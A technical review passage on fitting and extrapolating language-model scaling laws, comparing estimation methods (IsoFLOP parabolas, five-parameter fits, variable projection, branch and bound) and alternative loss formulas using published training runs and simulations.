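Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain why the range of ratios matters so much. Suppose every run uses the same ratio k, so that D = kN. If α and β are equal, the additive form becomes

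L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))/N^α

and the runs determine only the sum in brackets. Any split between A and B that preserves the sum fits equally well, yet the recommended number of tokens per parameter depends on that split. With exponents that are merely close, the split is very uncertain.

The study trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of comparisons, designs that varied model size and data more independently of each other were better at predicting held-out runs. Of 24 published designs that could be reconstructed, 11, including Chinchilla's, passed the study's test for a wide enough spread of data-to-size ratios. Most of the 13 that failed missed the threshold by less than a factor of four, so their fits can still be useful but only weakly determine the split between model size and data.

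### Predicting the loss of published models

In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Leshem Choshen, Yang Zhang and Jacob Andreas collected losses from 485 published models and fitted over 1,000 scaling laws. The models came from more than 40 families, each with a shared architecture and training data. For each family, the researchers set aside the largest model, fitted the additive form to the smaller ones and measured the percentage error in the predicted loss of the largest.

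The best error was typically 4%. Training the same model again from a different random seed can change the loss by up to about 4%, which limits how low the error can go. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one gave an average error of 18%.

Including checkpoints from the middle of training made the predictions substantially more accurate than using only the end of each run, but including the earliest checkpoints made them less accurate. For some models, including the OPT and Pythia families, the error was above 15% with all the data and between 4% and 10% when checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens were excluded.

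Choshen and colleagues recommend fitting to at least five models, which can be small. Larger models usually help, but a single unlucky run can spoil a fit, and they found no good way to spot one in advance. They left out each model in turn and predicted it from the others, but in 58% of cases, dropping the hardest-to-predict model gave the worst error on the real target. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that each observation in the designs they study comes from one run with one seed, so variation between seeds passes directly into the fitted law.

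### Accurate losses with uncertain exponents

Li and colleagues found that checkpoints helped less reliably. Adding them sometimes made the fits steadier and closer to Chinchilla's, but the effect depended on the other choices. The two findings are compatible because Choshen and colleagues score the predicted loss, while Li and colleagues look at the recommended split between model size and data.

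Loss changes very little near the best split between model size and training data, so predicting the loss well is much easier than locating the optimum. The faulty Chinchilla fit nearly halved the recommended model size, but training at that size would have raised the loss by only about 0.15%, according to Epoch's fit. The 4% error that Choshen and colleagues set as a standard is more than 25 times as large, so a law can meet it and still be wrong about the best model size by a factor of two.

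In one of their own experiments, they took A and the model-size exponent α from another study's models and fitted only the remaining parameters to each new family. For the OLMo family, a fit to checkpoints from 1-billion-parameter models predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1%. The method was less accurate for OPT, with an error of 15% when extrapolating from 30 billion to 175 billion parameters.

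Fitting to intermediate checkpoints can also bias the exponents while still giving good loss predictions. Halfway through a run with a decaying learning rate, the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for that length. The fit therefore mixes some of the improvement from the decay into the estimated effect of extra data, which would tend to make β too high. The predictions can still be good if the target model uses the same kind of schedule, because its loss curve has the same distortion. But the recommended split between parameters and data depends on the exponents, so it can still be wrong. A constant learning rate avoids the problem, and Porian and colleagues got their exponent of 0.497 from checkpoints of constant-rate runs.

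Choshen and colleagues also found that the five fitted parameters vary together across families. Three combinations of them account for 99.49% of the variance. In most families log A rises in a straight line with α, and log B with β. If log A = c + α·log N₀, the size penalty becomes

A/N^α = e^c·(N₀/N)^α

so every family on the line has the same penalty at size N₀, and a different α only tilts the curve around that point. Choshen and colleagues suggest that scaling laws may need fewer than five parameters. But fitting errors could produce the same pattern, because runs that pin down the penalty at typical model sizes leave A and α free to offset each other. Published models can't settle which explanation is right, since nobody knows their true exponents.

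## Tests on simulated data and the range of equally good fits

Nobody knows the true exponents of a real family of models, so researchers test fitting methods on simulated data. They choose values for E, A, B, α and β, use the additive form to calculate the losses of simulated training runs, and apply a fitting method to those losses. If the data contain no noise and the fitted exponents differ from the chosen ones, the method is biased.

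### Why a parabola misses the minimum

Czech and colleagues tested Approach 2 on simulated data, with 15 model sizes at each of five budgets from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOPs. The data had no noise, and the sizes were spread evenly around the true optimum. The fitted parabolas gave the best split exactly when α and β were equal, but not with the exponents from the Chinchilla paper.

The error comes from the shape of an IsoFLOP curve. Let u = ln(N/N*), so that u is zero at the best model size. Because the balance condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β holds at that point, the loss above E is proportional to

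e^(−αu)/α + e^(βu)/β

Close to the optimum, and leaving out a constant, this is approximately

(α + β)·u²/2 − (α² − β²)·u³/6

The u² term is the parabola that Approach 2 assumes. The u³ term makes the loss curve lopsided. If α is larger than β, a model that is too small by some factor has a higher loss than a model that is too large by the same factor. Because a parabola is symmetrical, the best-fitting one then puts the minimum at too large a model. When α = β, the loss curve is symmetrical and the error disappears.

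Suppose an analyst trains only three models at one budget: one at the best size, one at half that size and one at twice that size. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the expression above equals 6.664 for the small model, 6.513 for the middle one and 6.660 for the large one. The parabola through these points has its minimum at u ≈ 0.005, so it overstates N* by about 0.5%. If the outer models are instead 16 times smaller and 16 times larger than the best one, the values are 9.193, 6.513 and 8.908, and the parabola overstates N* by about 8%. The shift in u is roughly (α − β)·h²/6, where h is the logarithm of the factor between the best size and each outer size. Increasing that factor from 2 to 16 makes h four times larger and the error about 16 times larger.

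With 15 points per curve, the errors are somewhat smaller. Czech and colleagues found that Approach 2 understated the best token count by 0.3% when the sizes ranged over a factor of 2 on either side, and by 5.1% for a factor of 16. Their 4.1% figure for the widest range is the relative error in the logarithm of the fitted line's constant, not in the token count.

This error doesn't affect the allocation exponent a. The shift depends on α, β and the spacing of the models, but not on C, so Approach 2 overestimates N* by the same factor at every budget. On a plot of log N* against log C, all the points move up by the same distance, so the slope, a, doesn't change. The recommended model is slightly too large at every scale, but the percentage error doesn't grow with extrapolation.

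### Sampling around the wrong sizes

An analyst has to guess where the minimum is when choosing the model sizes. If the guess is wrong by the same factor at every budget, the estimates again shift by a constant and a is unaffected. If the guess gets worse as compute grows, the shift varies with the budget and changes the slope of the fitted line.

To measure this, Czech and colleagues simulated runs whose center started at the best token count for the lowest budget and drifted to three times that count for the highest. With α = β and the narrowest range of sizes, the drift raises the exponent b from 0.500 to about 0.504, and the recommended token count at 10^24 FLOPs is 6% too high. In an earlier web version of the study, Czech and colleagues list the errors in the token count at 10^24 FLOPs for less symmetrical curves:

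| Range on either side of the center | Chinchilla exponents, correct center | Center 3× too high | Center drifts to 3× | α three times β, correct center | Center 3× too high | Center drifts to 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% | −1.7% | +19.2% | +34.6% |
| Factor of 4 | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% | −6.5% | +14.4% | +30.0% |
| Factor of 8 | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% | −13.9% | +7.0% | +23.0% |
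| Factor of 16 | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% | −23.1% | −2.4% | +14.0% |

A wider range increases the error from the parabola but reduces the error from a misplaced center, so no single width is reliable. The 0.2% error is that small only because two errors happen to cancel. With the Chinchilla exponents, the largest error in the table is about 12%, much smaller than the threefold change in recommended tokens per parameter that five outliers caused in the Chinchilla refits. A threefold gap between α and β is near the upper end of published estimates.

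### The cost for Llama 3

Fitting errors can be larger in real experiments than in these simulations. Czech and colleagues recovered the IsoFLOP runs that Meta had published for Llama 3. Their Approach 2 fit gave b = 0.5368, which matches Meta's published 0.537. Extrapolated to the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs used to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, this fit gives an optimal token count about 60% higher than Approach 3 does on the same runs.

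To estimate the cost, they took the loss that the Approach 3 fit predicts for this split, then calculated the smaller budget that would reach the same loss with the best split. The difference was 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. This figure reflects a disagreement between two fits, so the money is wasted only if Approach 3 is right.

The lopsided shape of the loss curves explains little of the disagreement between the two approaches, because Llama 3's fitted exponents are nearly equal. When Czech and colleagues simulated runs with those exponents and let the center of the sampled token counts drift to three times the best value, the waste was only 0.2%. The placement of Meta's real runs mattered much more. The two approaches nearly agreed once the team removed points far to one side of a minimum and budgets without a clear minimum.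 Approach 2 is therefore reasonable for text models if the runs surround the minimum at every budget. It is riskier where α and β differ more. In simulations based on two published multimodal models, the waste was 8% and 10%.

### Solving for three parameters at a time

Approach 3 avoids the parabola, but it searches over five parameters at once. The condition number measures how difficult such a search is by comparing how sharply the fitting loss curves in its steepest and flattest directions. For noise-free runs with α = 0.465 and β = 0.155, Czech and colleagues calculated a condition number of about 3.5 × 10^11. The steep directions are mostly changes in the exponents, and the flat ones are almost entirely changes in A and B. An optimizer like L-BFGS can therefore fit the exponents and then stop because the loss is barely improving, while A and B are still wrong. Fitting the logarithms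 of A and B, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, reduces this difference in curvature.

Variable projection takes A, B and E out of the search altogether. For any given α and β, N^(−α) and D^(−β) are known numbers for every run, so the additive form becomes an ordinary linear regression with coefficients E, A and B. The procedure has three steps:

1. Try 32 values of α with 32 values of β, and solve for E, A and B by least squares at each of the 1,024 pairs.
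2. Start a local optimizer from the pair with the smallest error.
3. Let it adjust α and β, solving for the other three parameters again at every step.

The remaining search has a condition number of about 11. It also covers the possible parameter values more densely, since a grid of 1,024 starting points over all five parameters would include only four values of each.

Making the search easier doesn't add information to the data. The condition number is a ratio, so it can be low even when the fitting loss is nearly flat in every direction and many pairs of exponents fit about equally well. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) describes a related problem with sums of several power laws in model size, whose terms are hard to tell apart when the data cover a narrow range of sizes. It recommends training models over a wider range or fitting fewer parameters.

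Czech and colleagues then compared the methods on noisy data. They used the same unequal exponents, for which the true a is 0.25, and let the center of the runs drift. They used each method to fit 9,216 simulated datasets, with two to four budgets and 4 to 32 runs per budget.

| Method | Largest error in a |
|---|---|
| Approach 2 | 716% |
| Approach 3 from one random starting point | 296% |
| Approach 3 from a grid, squared error on the loss | 74% |
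| Approach 3 from a grid, log-sum-exp form and squared error on the log of the loss | 44% |
| Variable projection | 34% |

Noise is a more likely cause of an error of 716% than the parabola's bias, which Czech and colleagues blame for Approach 2's largest errors. The estimated minimum is −q/(2p), so it can land almost anywhere when noise makes the fitted curvature p close to zero. The noise was also severe, with a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2 in the loss, compared with the 0.01 to 0.05 the team estimated from real experiments.

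A fairer test used that lower noise, equal exponents and correct centers, so Approach 2 had no bias. The variance of its estimates was still about eight times that of Approach 3 or variable projection, so an analyst would need roughly eight times as many runs to get the same precision from Approach 2.

The choice between variable projection and a careful Approach 3 matters less. In the web version, Czech and colleagues reported that a five-parameter search with exact gradients could miss α by 5% even on noise-free data. In the later paper, the errors were around 0.00001%, presumably because of better optimizer settings. Variable projection also requires squared error on the loss itself. Mlodozeniec and Frei point out that it doesn't directly apply to the Huber loss on logarithms. In their experience the Huber loss extrapolates better, but they give no figures.

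### How different equally good fits can be

A search from a grid of starting points returns the best fit it has found, but no measure of how much better the best possible fit would be. Mlodozeniec and Frei, in work from October 2026, supplied that measure with a method called branch and bound. They first rewrote the additive form as

L = E + P·r^(ln(N/N_min)) + Q·s^(ln(D/D_min))

where N_min and D_min are the smallest model size and token count in the data, P and Q are the two penalties at those values, r = e^(−α) and s = e^(−β). Neither logarithm is ever negative for the runs in the data, so increasing any of the five parameters can never lower a predicted loss. This makes it easy to put limits on a whole "box" of parameter values, meaning a range for each of the five. Setting every parameter to its lowest value gives the lowest prediction in the box for every run, and setting every parameter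 to its highest value gives the highest.

If a run's measured loss lies outside these limits, every fit in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer limit. Averaging the penalties for these minimum misses gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box. The algorithm discards a box when its bound is higher than the lowest fitting loss found so far, and otherwise cuts it in half and checks both halves. It stops when no remaining box could lower the fitting loss by more than a chosen tolerance. This proves that the best fit found has a fitting loss within that tolerance of the lowest in the original box, whether or not the additive form is correct.

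Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the method to four real sets of training runs: 123 from Chinchilla, 133 from Llama 3, 149 from Apple and 81 from Delphi, which is an open set. The usual L-BFGS search, from 3,125 starting points, ended with a fitting loss between 2% and 180% above the minimum. On the Llama 3 runs, a grid of only 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

They then looked for other parameter values that fitted the runs at least as well as the L-BFGS result but gave the highest or lowest prediction at 300 times the largest training compute. All predictions assumed 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the collection, the two extreme fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a target loss. Branch and bound was too slow to certify these ranges, so they used local search from 20 starting points. The true ranges may therefore be wider,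 but not narrower.

Better optimization would narrow the ranges but might not remove them. In a simulated example with ten runs and a three-parameter curve in compute alone, two fits within 1% of the minimum fitting loss still differed by a factor of about 75 in compute. Mlodozeniec and Frei deliberately made this example ambiguous by generating the losses from a curve whose exponent changes partway, so it shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

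The 14-fold to 146-fold ranges depend on how well L-BFGS happened to do, because a poor search sets a loose standard that more fits meet. They are therefore not confidence intervals, which depend on how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training runs. The ranges also give the two extremes without indicating how probable either is, and they take the noise in each run as given.

The disagreement also looks larger in compute ratios than in loss. Under Epoch's corrected Chinchilla fit, using 14 times Chinchilla's compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 3%, and using 146 times lowers it by about 5%. The curves are almost flat in this range, so small differences in loss between them correspond to large differences in compute.

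Mlodozeniec and Frei report no ranges for the exponent a. Their predictions all use the same number of tokens per parameter, so these predictions can't show how much the recommended split varies among equally good fits. A version of their algorithm that maps all near-optimal parameter values could measure this variation, but it is too slow at the tolerances that matter for these datasets.

### When the formula itself changes

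Both studies take the additive form for granted. Czech and colleagues generated their simulated losses from it, which favors methods that fit it directly, and Mlodozeniec and Frei searched only among its possible parameters. The form implies that doubling the training data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues, at Meta, tested this by estimating the slopes of the loss directly from training runs, and found that extra data helped larger models more. Their formula, Skaling, allows for this with one more exponent:

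L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

This is the additive form when k = 1, and when k is below 1, a larger model gains more from extra data. The allocation exponent a is β/(α+β) in both cases.

The team fitted both formulas to 302 of the 404 runs in the main Farseer grid, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and to their own SK-Grid, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion. They used the same optimizer and Huber loss for each. The values of a below follow from the rounded exponents.

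| Runs | Formula | α | β | k | E | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Additive | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Farseer | Skaling | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| SK-Grid | Additive | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.48 |
| SK-Grid | Skaling | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.14 | 0.46 |

On SK-Grid, α and β roughly double but a hardly changes. On Farseer, a rises from 0.47 to 0.55, and the recommendations for large models diverge. At 2 × 10^25 FLOPs, the additive form gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while Skaling and the direct estimates from the slopes give 20 to 40. The additive form's figure is roughly 10 to 20 times higher, although the paper's main text mentions a 100-fold discrepancy. These figures are extrapolated to almost 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the main Farseer grid.

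Skaling predicts held-out runs better in most of the tests. For Farseer models larger than any in the fit, the average error fell from 1.48% to 0.47%. For three SK-Grid runs with both larger models and more data, it fell from 5.17% to 0.70%. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, the fitted k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate.

Some of the additive form's errors come from the fitting method. Videau and colleagues also fitted the differences in loss between pairs of runs, where one run had the larger model, at least as much data and the lower loss. E cancels out of these differences, so it can't distort the estimates of the other parameters. On the seven largest Farseer runs, this reduced the additive form's error from 2.46% to 0.79%, which is lower than Skaling's error with either fitting method. On SK-Grid, Skaling remained far more accurate.

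The extra exponent k also adds to the ambiguity. Lowering k makes the loss level off more slowly, but a lower E can offset this, and no run is large enough to separate the two effects. This is probably why E is almost zero in the Farseer fit. A richer formula also doesn't make up for a narrow set of runs. Kricheli and colleagues found that even formulas with an interaction between N and D remain ill-conditioned when every run has the same number of tokens per parameter.

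Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who trained the Farseer models, reached the opposite conclusion about the trend. In *Predictable Scale*, they fitted a nine-parameter formula in which the effect of data depends on model size, and found that the best number of tokens per parameter rises steadily with compute. They note that recent models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 also have high ratios. This is weak support, because developers often train models on more data than is compute-optimal to get good enough performance from a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

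Differences in how parameters are counted may partly explain why Skaling's ratio falls with compute on Farseer but rises on SK-Grid. The Farseer counts exclude embeddings. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, excluding them raised the exponent a, and a higher a makes the ratio fall faster or rise more slowly. The SK-Grid counts appear to include embeddings, since the embedding table alone would take up about 86 million of the smallest model's 134 million parameters.
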